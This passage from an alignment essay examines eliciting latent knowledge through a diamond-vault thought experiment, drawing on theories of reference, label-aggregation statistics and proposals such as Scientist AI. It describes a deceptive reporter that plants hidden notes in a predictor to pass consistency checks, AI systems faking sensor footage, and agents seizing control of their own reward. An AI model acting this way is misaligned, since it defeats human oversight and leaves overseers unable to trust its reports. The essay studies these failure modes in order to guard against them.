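Donald Davidson's solution adds a second person. He had argued against Quine that meaning depends on distant causes, and he later used what he called triangulation to explain which distant cause matters. In *The Second Person* (1992), he imagines a child who responds in a similar way whenever a table is nearby, and an adult who notices this because the adult also finds tables similar. Davidson locates the stimulus where a line from the child to the table meets a line from the adult to the table. If the child were alone, the cause might equally be the table or a pattern on the child's retina.

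The rule can't select either person's belief, because each belief lies on only one line. It is also less likely to go back too far. Both lines lead back through the table to the carpenter who made it, but they meet at the table first, so the rule can select the table as the nearest common cause.

If the vault's labellers all watch the same footage, the nearest cause their labels share is the picture, so triangulation has the same problem as Bergström's nearest publicly observable cause. Davidson could reply that triangulation also requires people to respond to each other, and that the labellers would tell each other they were discussing a diamond and not a screen. They surely would, but anyone who relies on this reply must already know what the labellers mean by "diamond".

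### Estimating an answer nobody knows

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a precise statistical version of the common-cause idea, a method for combining several people's judgments when nobody knows the right answers. In their example, anaesthetists assessed how fit patients were for an anaesthetic.

The model gives each case a hidden true answer, Z, and gives each labeller an error rate, which can differ between "yes" cases and "no" cases. It assumes that, given Z, the labellers' errors are independent. For three labellers:

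P(L₁, L₂, L₃) = Σ P(Z) · P(L₁ | Z) · P(L₂ | Z) · P(L₃ | Z)

The sum covers both possible values of Z.

Dawid and Skene estimate the probable answers and each labeller's error rates in turn, using each to work out the other. They start with a guess at the answers, such as the majority answer in each case, and estimate the error rates as if the guess were right. They use those rates to calculate a new probability for each answer, then repeat both steps until the estimates settle. The results can differ from a majority vote. Suppose one labeller turns out to be wrong 10% of the time and two others 30% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the accurate labeller answers "yes" and the others answer "no", the odds are still about 5 to 3 in favour of "yes".

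The method generally needs at least three labellers. Three labellers can produce eight combinations of labels, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers for the model's seven unknowns (six error rates and the overall frequency of "yes"). Two labellers supply only three numbers for five unknowns. A third labeller also helps distinguish the diamond from one person's private belief. With only two labellers, conditioning on that belief would make their labels independent, just as conditioning on the diamond does. With three, the other two people's labels would still be correlated.

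Causes that are too early fail the same test. Knowing whether the diamond was there last night doesn't make this morning's labels independent, because a theft at dawn would change all of them together. The model also fits equally well if "yes" and "no" swap places and the labellers are usually wrong. The usual way to settle this ambiguity is to assume that most labellers are right more often than not.

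If three labellers each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong whenever two or three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8% of cases. With nine such labellers, the figure falls to 0.09%.

### When everyone sees the same fake

In the vault, a fake picture may fool everyone who watches the footage. Suppose the mix of cases is the same as before (90% present, 8% visibly absent, 2% absent behind a convincing fake), but each of three labellers misjudges what the picture shows 10% of the time, at random. The majority then gets the fact wrong in 4.7% of cases, and using nine labellers only reduces this to 2.1%.

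The more serious problem is that the hidden variable the method recovers, Z, is how the room looks to people instead of whether the diamond is there. When the diamond is absent, each labeller says "yes" 26% of the time. If their errors were independent given the fact, all three would say "yes" in 1.8% of those cases. They do so in 14.7%, because a fake affects all of them at once. Given how the room looks, their errors are independent, and each labeller is wrong 10% of the time. The model's assumption of independent errors therefore holds exactly when Z is the appearance, but not when Z is the fact.

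The method also becomes far too confident. After three "yes" labels, it estimates the chance that Z is "no" at about one in 8,400. The actual chance that the diamond is missing is one in 46, however many more labellers agree.

People can share an error even when nobody is deceiving them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. If a thousand people were surveyed, most would say the lines look unequal, but measuring them with a ruler would show that they are equal. A shared education can have the same effect if everyone learned a mistake from the same textbook.

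In general, tracing reports to a common cause leads to the fact only if the routes share no variable downstream of it. Meeting this condition isn't enough, though. Suppose the builders put a scale under the pedestal and treat its reading as a fourth report. The scale doesn't depend on the picture, so the four routes share no variable downstream of the diamond. Yet the appearance still makes all four reports independent, because once the picture is fixed, only random slips affect the labels. The model keeps the appearance as Z and treats the scale as a source that is sometimes wrong.

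A second instrument, such as a heat tester, would make this solution fail. Whenever a fake was up, the scale and the tester would both report no diamond, and the appearance couldn't explain why they agreed. To recover the fact, the method needs at least three routes from the diamond to the labels that share no step after the diamond. The builders could get three by treating everyone who watches the footage as one source, alongside the scale and the tester. But they would need to know which sources to group, and they can't learn this from the labels alone when every route runs through the same picture.

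### Instruments and other AIs

Instruments are probably the best source of independent routes, because visual illusions don't affect a scale. But they still involve some human judgment. A heat tester measures how quickly a stone conducts heat, and people decide which readings count as "diamond". Many of these testers misidentify moissanite as diamond, because this different mineral also conducts heat well. The readings also have to enter the model as separate reports. If the labeller looks at the scale before answering, its reading affects the label through the labeller's belief, as in all the other routes.

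Independence can also disappear once the vault is in use, because a powerful search for good-looking plans will keep any plan that fools every instrument at once. A vote among the instruments would then not protect against such a plan. It would be better to use the training reports to find the variable in the predictor that explains them all, and then read that variable directly. Even this does not rule out a rival variable, "a diamond, or something that fools all these instruments".

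Other AI systems could supply large numbers of reports cheaply, but they seem to make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge whether answers are good. Among ten such judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and together the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same figure:

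10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If the correlation stayed at 0.21, a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors. They also found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges or only a small group share an error, and they recommend using trusted examples to choose the method. That advice is sensible, but it requires some cases in which people already know the truth.

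*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar limit. As its panel grew, the number of effectively independent votes levelled off at about 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset, and the full panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Dawid and Skene's method could improve on a plain vote by giving the better models more weight. But it would judge each model by its agreement with the rest, so when only one model was right, it would tend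 to count that model as mistaken.

Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include reading the instructions too literally and sharing assumptions from training, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement among the human raters.

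These studies concern exams and grading, and a correlation of 0.21 still leaves some independent information. But language models learn largely from what people write, so they are likely to pick up mistakes that are common among people. This makes them a doubtful check on human labels. An AI trained mostly on instrument readings would probably be a better check.

### "Someone said X" and "X"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability of statements and has no goals of its own. It treats nearly everything it reads as a fallible report. If its training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system observes only that somebody wrote it. Whether the sentence is true is a hidden variable, which may be one of the reasons somebody wrote it.

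*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally. The design first sorts the data into two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. Such a record is true even if the source was wrong. It also lets the system learn which sources are reliable, much as Dawid and Skene estimate each labeller's error rate.

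The system then learns to explain these records with hidden variables, each named by a sentence. A component called the Explainer proposes the variables. When the record is that someone said X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and the system must give it a probability. People can later ask how probable X is, not just how probable it is that someone would say X. In the vault example, a guard's assurance that the diamond is safe would be a communication act, the camera's pixel values would be a measurement, and "the diamond is in the vault" would be a hidden variable.

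Naming a variable doesn't determine what it tracks. Bengio and colleagues expect "X is true" to track the fact because X has to fit many kinds of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that follow from X or contradict it. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what many sources say about it. Facts also constrain each other, whereas two people can make claims that contradict each other. A meaning that diverged from the fact would take extra bits to describe, and it would have to explain the data better to justify them.

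In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The system doesn't have to believe them, however many there are, because the other data about the planet fit better with the explanation that they share a false belief. Those data don't depend on what the group believes. But Bengio also said that for most topics people would like to ask about, such as psychology, history or what people want, the system usually has nothing to learn from except what people have said.

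### Fact or consensus

On those topics, the hidden variable might represent the experts' consensus instead of the fact. If 100 textbooks all repeat the same mistake, a model in which each textbook goes wrong independently 2% of the time needs 564 bits to account for this. A model that includes the consensus as a variable, also wrong 2% of the time, needs about 5.6 bits if the textbooks follow it. A good predictor will therefore represent the consensus somewhere. Like the picture in the vault, the consensus is influenced by the fact and shared by all the reports, so it is a natural candidate for "X is true".

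Bengio and colleagues argue that a model with hidden facts explains people's claims better than a model that treats each claim as basic. This is plausible, but the second model is a weak alternative. Consensus can also explain many claims at once, in many languages, and it explains them better than the fact does wherever the experts are wrong.

The best reply is that the system can have separate variables for "X is true" and "most experts believe X". Its data include many statements that everyone believed something false. Reading "true" as "accepted by today's experts" can explain some of these statements, because today's experts agree that earlier ones made mistakes. But that reading can't represent the possibility that today's experts are themselves wrong about X. Developers could therefore ask the system how likely it is that X is false and nearly all experts believe it. If the answer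 were close to zero even for poorly tested theories, "X is true" would probably have come to mean consensus.

Consensus can also enter when the data are sorted into facts and communication acts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are true, but they are conclusions people drew from a large body of evidence, not instrument readings. If experts were wrong about even a few such statements, labeling them as facts would teach the system to match expert opinion. Elsewhere in their paper, Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories as communication acts, which is safer. They specify requirements for the sorting but not yet an algorithm.

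A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises the related objection that a system can't work out the correct causal model from data alone, without either causal assumptions or the ability to act. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues build in this ordering. It rules out a textbook as a cause of the earlier fact it describes, but it can't determine whether the fact or the consensus caused the textbook's claim, because both came before the textbook.

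Bengio and colleagues present their assumptions about hidden facts as premises that need testing. They also acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the system might hold information that it can't express in sentences. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that this is tolerable because, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident answers even if it failed to report some of the information it holds. This guarantee depends on how the system interprets the question. If it has learned to treat "the diamond is there" as "people would agree that the diamond is there", it could confidently answer "yes" when the diamond is missing but a fake is good enough to fool people.

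When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He had arguments that the meaning of the hidden variables shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking their meaning against an ordinary language model. This should catch a variable that has drifted to something unrelated, but it is less likely to catch drift towards consensus, because ordinary language models also learn from what people say.

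Historical mistakes might provide a better check. Developers could look for questions that most experts got wrong even though the measurements available at the time supported the right answer. They would train the system only on material from before the experts changed their minds, and see whether its answers matched the measurements or the majority opinion.

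## Counterfactual tests and ideal conditions

Real and fake diamonds can both lead a labeller to answer "yes", but fakes do so only because labellers already say "yes" to real ones. Real diamonds would get a "yes" even if nobody had ever made a fake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of meaning on this kind of difference. Applying it means considering what would happen if one of the causes stopped working, which can be worked out from a causal model but not from a record of labels alone.

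### Fakes depend on diamonds, and diamonds on belief

Fodor called the relation asymmetric dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a thought is about Xs if it is a law that Xs cause it, and if everything else that causes it does so only because Xs do, while Xs don't depend on those other causes in the same way. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, the theory would have the unwanted result that salivation in Pavlov's dogs means food, since a bell makes them salivate only because food did so earlier.

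The theory handles fakes well. If labellers stopped saying "yes" to diamonds, nobody would have a reason to make a picture look like one, and fakes would stop getting a "yes" too. But if labellers learned to spot every fake, diamonds would still get a "yes". So on this theory "yes" is about diamonds, not about "a diamond or a convincing fake picture", even though that combination fits the labels as well as the belief does.

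On the chain that leads to a label, however, the same reasoning goes past the diamond to the labeller's belief. If labellers misread their instructions and pressed "no" whenever they believed the diamond was there, diamonds would no longer produce a "yes". If instead a new coating made diamonds look like gravel on camera, diamonds would again stop producing a "yes", but anyone who did believe the diamond was there would still give one. The link from diamond to label therefore depends on the link from belief to label, and not the reverse, so Fodor's condition selects the belief. The same reasoning applied one step further along the chain selects the button press.

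Fodor knew of this difficulty as it applies to patterns on the retina. Boghossian reports in *Naturalizing Content* that Fodor replied that thoughts about cows don't depend on any definite set of patterns. With the right background knowledge, a person can recognise a cow from the barest glimpse or whiff, so almost any pattern could prompt a thought about cows on some occasion. The rival meaning would be a list of patterns that nobody could finish, and Fodor held that a simple word can't mean such a list.

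Boghossian accepts the reply for the sake of argument but thinks there is room to doubt it, and Adams and Aizawa challenge Fodor's reasoning directly in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997). The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further problem. If many patterns lead from dogs to the thought of a dog, breaking the link from one pattern leaves the link from dogs intact, because the other patterns still work. But breaking the link from dogs, by changing how dogs look and sound, also leaves the link from every pattern intact. No single link then supports all the rest, so the theory assigns the thought no meaning at all, and Fodor's reply may rule out the wrong meaning without establishing the right one.

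This argument is even weaker in the vault, because a fixed camera can produce only a finite, though enormous, number of pictures, and they all affect the label only through the labeller's belief. Fodor could fairly object that his theory concerns thoughts, so it is the belief's meaning that needs explaining, and the label only inherits that meaning. The builders could respond by first finding the labeller's belief in the predictor and then looking for what that belief depends on. This would rule out the belief as a candidate, but not the picture.

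Boghossian's own objection concerns how Fodor's theory compares possible worlds. He argues that the theory amounts to finding the nearest possible world in which only one kind of thing causes a word, and taking that thing as the word's meaning. For "water", the nearest such world should be one in which only H2O causes the word, and not XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth. Fodor argued that it is, because people would apply "water" only to H2O if they could tell the liquids apart, while applying it only to XYZ would also require changing what they intend by the word. But a tiny change to the human nose might let people identify XYZ by smell, while making H2O identifiable might take large changes to people and their surroundings. By a purely physical measure, the world with the wrong meaning could then be the nearer one. Counting changes of intention more heavily would fix this,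 but the theory would then rely on intentions, which it was supposed to explain.

The vault's builders don't share that concern about intentions. But they need a way to measure the distance between states of the predictor, and they may not have one. Sam Marks's test for sudden jumps in a reporter's answers has the same problem.

### When everything works well

Dennis Stampe (1977) proposed that a sign means what causes it in normal conditions. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years, even though a terrible summer can leave no ring. Likewise, a "yes" would mean whatever causes it when the camera works, the light is good and the labeller is paying attention.

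Assuming ideal conditions removes the labeller's mistakes, but it doesn't separate the fact from the labeller's belief about it, and neither do flawless labels. As conditions improve, the belief matches the fact more closely, so the two become harder to tell apart.

Fred Dretske's version (1981) replaced normal conditions with a period of learning. A teacher shows a student real dogs in good light, corrects mistakes, and then declares the training over. If a fox triggers the student's thought DOG after that, the student is mistaken. ARC's basic training plan closely resembles this, since it trains the reporter on easy cases and then uses it on hard ones.

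Fodor objected that a fox shown on the last day of school would have triggered the thought as well, so one could equally say that the student had learned "dog or fox" and now applies it correctly. Similarly, in the vault, a human labeller would have answered "yes" to a perfect fake shown during training, and training would have pushed the reporter to agree. Fodor wouldn't allow the natural reply that the teacher meant dogs and would have corrected the student, because it explains the student's meaning by the teacher's. The vault's builders can allow this reply, but it doesn't help them, because a teacher who can't recognise the fake can't correct anyone about it.

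Fodor also questioned why a meaning acquired in good conditions should carry over to bad ones. A thought might mean "dog" at noon and "dog or fox" at dusk. The same question matters in practice for the reporter, which could turn out to be a human simulator. A human simulator gives the answers a person would give, which are right in good conditions but can be wrong in bad ones.

Good conditions are also hard to recognise. Boghossian gives the example of someone in Australia who sees a currawong, a black-and-white bird, and thinks "Lo, a magpie" because they believe that Australia has no currawongs. Another person might make the same mistake because they trust the Pope and the Pope has called the bird a magpie. Almost any background belief could lead to the error, so a description of ideal conditions would have to exclude an endless series of beliefs. Checking that it had excluded them would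 require already knowing what people's mental states mean, which is a serious problem for a theory that has to define meaning without mentioning it. The builders need only a large set of cases in which they are nearly certain of the answer, and they can probably get one, but those cases would still not favour the fact over the belief as the cause of the labels.

### What a fully informed labeller would say

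A bolder condition idealises the labeller as well as the viewing conditions. "Diamond" would apply to whatever the labeller would call a diamond if fully informed. This idealised belief, B*, is determined by the situation and by how the labeller reasons. Nobody need ever hold it, so it isn't one of the causes of Tuesday's "yes".

B* equals F in every case if the information is enough to determine whether the diamond is there and the person draws the right conclusion from it. If being "fully informed" includes being told whether the diamond is there, B* trivially equals F, but somebody would first have to find that information in the predictor. If it includes only what people could observe or learn, B* can differ from F.

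Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that behaves exactly like water except in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where nobody could live long enough to take a measurement. A person who had made every observation humans can make would call it water. But on Kripke's account, "water" refers only to H2O. Even if the lakes had always contained traces of ABC, it would be an impurity, like the fool's gold in Kripke's sample.

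A vault owner might accept a substitute stone if nothing in ordinary life would ever reveal the substitution. The gap between B* and F is more worrying when the predictor can detect differences that people can't, because a search for plans that look good can exploit those differences.

### Labels from people who know more

One way to approach B* in practice is to collect labels from people who know more than someone watching the video. Christiano and colleagues start with a trusted person who operates the vault by hand and tries to fool the observers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator, who knows that number 9 was used, supplies the label, so a reporter that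 simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better observer, which uses the same human model of the world but reasons with it as thoroughly as it can. In effect, this observer checks all hundred weaknesses. It catches everything a human operator could plan, unless the predictor itself misses the tampering, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. So no training case favours the direct translator. Later, the vault's AI might corrupt the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. The direct translator would report this, but the simulated observer would see nothing wrong.

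In the vault example, the target changes when better-informed people supply the labels. As before, the diamond is absent in 10% of cases and labellers press the wrong button on 1% of labels. The better-informed labellers miss only 2% of absences, compared with 20% for the ordinary labeller, and whatever fools the better-informed labellers also fools the ordinary one.

| What a forecaster knows | Average loss per label |
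|---|---|
| The ordinary labeller's belief | 0.181 bits |
| Whether the diamond is there | 0.092 bits |
| The better-informed labeller's belief | 0.081 bits |

Over 10,000 labels, the fact now beats the ordinary labeller's belief by about 900 bits. This large improvement might be decisive if the reporter had no simple way to represent the better-informed person, but that person's belief still beats the fact by about 110 bits. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues' theorems, the better-informed person is still an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, though fewer of them.

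AI assistants could extend the labellers' knowledge much further by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. They might do this under schemes such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, generously, that all this works and that the assistants are honest. They object that gradient descent, which trained the predictor, may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the AI, and within that limit the assistants may never teach people everything the predictor has learned. The reporter can then simulate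 the best-informed labeller possible within the limit.

This argument is weaker than the one about the operator because it depends on the budget. The Alignment Research Center uses "human simulator" to mean a model of the limit of a long process in which AI helps people train better AI, which then helps them in turn. It grants that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might be right about everything, but it says somebody would have to show this.

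Christiano and colleagues also consider imitative generalisation, which searches through possible changes to people's model of the world for the one that lets them predict best. People would then adopt the resulting model and use it to label the videos. This model should be as good as any that gradient descent can find, leaving no gap between the two to exploit. But it may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could forecast the pixels perfectly and still not know how to answer the question.

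This returns to the original problem, in which a person looks at an alien model that predicts well. Christiano and colleagues don't think the person's position is hopeless. They compare it to being handed the program that runs our universe, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walking around. Working out the program from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but the correct match between its parts and everyday objects might "click into place" within a few years. However, they have no account of how people would know that a match was correct.

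In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski takes idealised belief to its limit by having the reporter answer each question with the probability that perfect human reasoning would assign after examining the predictor's entire computation. Demski admits that this is slightly absurd, since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out, but he makes a good argument for it as a standard. If unlimited reflection would lead people to trust some better reporter, their idealised judgment would already take its advice. Otherwise, they could never rationally rely on it. Unlike the simulated observer, who sees only the video, the idealised person reads the predictor's state.

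Some entrants in ARC's contest wanted to avoid human judgment by training in a simulated world, where the programmers know where the diamond is because they put it there. The labels would then depend on the diamond's actual location. ARC doubts that anyone could build enough simulations that closely resemble reality, and a reporter that translated honestly in simulation might not do so in the real world. If developers used trained AI models to generate the simulations, they would again face the original problem of finding out what those models represent.

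### Experiments that favour the button

An AI that is unsure whether people mean strawberries or "whatever makes User2 press the button" might run an experiment to find out. Yudkowsky explains why this goes wrong. The AI needs a case in which the two hypotheses disagree, so it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty. The resulting label is positive, which contradicts the strawberry hypothesis. A test with a convincing plastic strawberry similarly shows the AI that what User2 believes matters more than what is on the pedestal.

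The order of the chain determines these results. An experiment that sets the belief to "yes" and the fact to "no" yields a "yes" label, and so does one that sets the button to "pressed" and the belief to "no". When the AI sets any two links to conflict, the label matches whichever is closer to it in the chain. By setting these links, the AI interferes with the channel people were using to tell it what they meant.

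The vault's reporter can't physically intervene, but a training method runs experiments when it chooses which cases people should label. An efficient method would choose cases where the leading hypotheses disagree, which are the cases that involve tampering. If it shows the labeller a perfectly faked video, the labeller will answer "yes", and the method will wrongly treat that label as information about diamonds.

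Yudkowsky's remedy is for the AI to ask people instead of running a test. It would put the alternatives to them in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail and from several angles, including the fact that the strawberry is plastic. A person who reads that description will say the object isn't a strawberry. This works because the description gives the person the fact as well as the appearance. The remedy also requires the AI to describe the hypothetical case truthfully in human terms, which is what the reporter was meant to learn.

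*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops the same argument for agents that learn from reward. In its example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. The agent can model its reward as either the number on the box (the distant model) or the number the camera sees (the near model). Both models fit all the agent's experience until it holds a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the agent then receives a reward of 1, that rules out the distant model. According to the abstract, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". An agent that concludes this has a reason to take control of its own reward.

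In the published version, the conclusion holds "given a few assumptions". Roughly, the agent must be able to think of the near model, as a person would, and must plan rationally and understand what it can gain by learning. It must not start with a strong bias towards the distant model. It must expect to lose little by running the experiment, whichever model is true. To then seize control of its reward, it must also have a way to do so that people can't prevent.

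A designer has the most influence over the assumption about bias, for example by penalising late variables. But a bias can't change the experiment's result. If the distant model ruled out the reward the agent actually received, the agent would have to reject that model even if it had started with million-to-one odds in its favour. A bias protects the distant model by making the test seem not worth the effort, so the bias would have to last as long as the agent could run the test by holding up a piece of paper, or could see the camera fail by accident.

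An interview with Cohen on the podcast Hear This Idea discusses a different reply, that such systems may not try to obtain reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so a system trained on strawberries might come to pursue strawberries and never form a theory about where its reward comes from. This is a reasonable doubt about what today's training methods would produce, but it does less to defend causal-explanatory reference-fixing, which is designed to compare theories about where the labels came from.

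Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to make such an agent safer, along with their concerns about each. The agent could care only about the near future, imitate people, avoid risks, or choose at random among the better actions that a person might plausibly take. These changes would make an agent less likely to hold up the paper, but it would not learn from them that people had meant the box. They also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what people want from what they do. This addresses the meaning of the signal, but the behaviour the agent learns from depends on what people believe.

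### Editing the predictor

People see the results of real experiments only on camera, so one solution is to run the experiment inside the predictor. In the only entry of its kind to win a prize in ARC's contest, Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor's state. The procedure starts with an ordinary case, in which the diamond is plainly safe. A person picks a question, such as "Is the diamond there?", and a different answer, such as "no". Training then looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, recomputes everything downstream, and asks the reporter further questions without telling it about the edit. People judge whether the answers make sense together.

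A counterfactual test uses information that labels lack. If an edit removes the diamond, then in the recomputed forecast the pedestal is empty, a scale under it reads zero, and a guard who checks is alarmed. If an edit changes only the labeller's belief, the label changes but the scale's reading doesn't. Downstream effects can therefore distinguish the fact from the belief even when the diamond was originally there and the labeller believed it was.

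A stricter version removes the diamond and holds the video fixed. The person who requested the edit knows that the diamond is gone, however good the video looks. A human simulator bases its answer only on the video, so it answers "yes", and training can penalise it. ARC's human operator gained an advantage over the observer in the same way, but could use only plans that a person can devise and carry out, a limit that doesn't apply to edits.

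But the person knows only which edit they requested. Making that edit requires knowing which of the predictor's variables amount to the diamond being gone, and anyone who knew that would already have a direct translator. So the proposal leaves the edit to the reporter, and the person can be sure only that the reporter labels the new state "diamond gone". Whether the diamond is gone in that state depends on whether the reporter applies the label correctly, which is what the test was supposed to find out. *ELK Thought Dump* acknowledges that considering the predictor's beliefs about imaginary cases leads back to the problem of translating those beliefs.

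The circularity may be harmless. People solve crosswords by checking uncertain answers against each other, and a reporter with the wrong meaning for "diamond" might be unable to keep its answers consistent across thousands of edits. An ordinary human simulator certainly has trouble doing this, because its answers depend only on the video. If the video is held fixed, no edit can change its answer to "no".

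A more deceptive reporter can pass the test. It checks one spot in the predictor's state and, when that spot looks normal, simulates a person watching the video. To make an edit, it writes a note there, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and then simulates a person who has watched the video and been told this. Writing the note is a smaller edit than actually removing the diamond, so a search for the smallest edit will select the note, and the reporter's later answers will be consistent. The Alignment Research Center adds that honest edits may be hard even to define if the predictor doesn't store its facts in predictable places.

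Demski noticed that the devious reporter looks suspicious because it reads the same spot whatever the question, but it could spread the note across many places. Developers could add random noise to erase notes, though a note with enough repetition would survive, and the noise might disturb an honest reporter's answers more than it disturbs the note. They could also have one reporter make the edit and another answer the questions, which works unless the two arrive at the same code. These measures all make cheating harder, and a developer with a real system might well want all of them, but none prevents cheating in the worst case that ARC cares about.

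Demski had earlier hoped to skip the reporter and compare the predictor's causal structure directly with the world's. In a computer model of a hurricane, raising the air pressure at one point changes the simulated storm much as it would change the real one, so one could look for the part of the predictor that responds to changes as a hurricane does. This fails when the predictor works backwards from effects to causes, for instance from a puddle to last night's rain. The puddle then comes before the rain in its computation, the reverse of their order in the world.

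Even if a reporter leaves no notes, people still judge its answers about imaginary cases, and they may be wrong about what causes what. Suppose thieves in this city always replace what they take with an exact weight, and the predictor has learned to predict this. The scale then won't read zero, and a judge who expects zero may mark down the honest answer. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over the causal stories people consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. An honest reporter would then get a small penalty for each surprising truth instead of failing outright. But the standard is still what people find plausible, so a reporter that gives the answers they expect about the edited vault will score at least as well as one that reports what the predictor predicts.

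## Tracing how each particular answer came about

So far the aim has been to find the variable in the predictor that "diamond" refers to and read off its value. The label chain can also be useful without deciding which link the word refers to. When labellers correctly answered "yes" in training, a diamond sat on the pedestal, light from it reached the camera, and they believed the picture. The vault's builders could ask whether each new "yes" came about in the same way. The "yes" in the case of the thief behind the screen didn't, whether "diamond" refers to the stone, the picture or the belief.

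### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues raise this question in an appendix on what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Their main concern is a forecast in which humans look safe on camera. Anyone who watches the footage will assume an ordinary history, in which the AI met people's needs, they went on living normally, and working sensors recorded them. But the footage would look the same if the camera were filming automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In these cases the footage could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way.

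The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary history from the others, but it doesn't have to describe the others. If someone kidnapped a person and sent a double, the reporter could even attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it didn't report that nothing had happened.

Suppose someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If a stranger has swapped it for a lookalike, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false. If the stranger replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but that explanation is still false.

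The approach also partly handles mistaken theories. Suppose people think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while the predictor represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter's answer should be that miasma was present, because something real produces such clusters and "miasma" is people's word for it. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be that there was no miasma, even though the guests are just as ill. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here and wouldn't reject a method for getting miasma wrong.

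Another example is a strawberry that an AI builds from atoms. People could argue about whether it is a strawberry. They could also argue about some of the later plants in a normal strawberry's ancestry, but not about a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

Tracing an answer's history works only when people can distinguish the possible histories in their own terms. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and a machine in his hollowed-out brain makes him say "Paris". The explanation "he learned it at school" is then false. But if she asks for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines altered the electric field in a neuron, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no more detailed story about how Bob picks numbers. Narrow elicitation would therefore miss manipulation that works through causes people treat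 as noise. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch it separately, by comparing the views a person ends up with to those the person would hold in other futures that looked equally good to them beforehand. Views that appear in few of those futures would suggest manipulation.

### Histories of words and histories of things

Kripke's account of names has the same structure. The chain of speakers behind "Feynman" ends at a naming that nobody disputes, just as the chain of plants and seeds ends at an undisputed strawberry plant. Fitting a description is not enough in either case.

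Kripke's chain is the history of a word, while the strawberry's is the history of a thing. On Kripke's account, gold is whatever belongs to the same kind as the original samples, however recently it formed. If every diamond in training came out of the ground, a test that requires an ordinary history would reject a laboratory-grown stone, which jewellers call a diamond. The test is therefore too strict as a theory of what "diamond" means. It does better with the vault owner's question of whether yesterday's diamond is still there. If someone replaced it overnight with a perfect duplicate, the answer is "no", even though the duplicate is also a diamond.

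### Why a reporter's answers fit together

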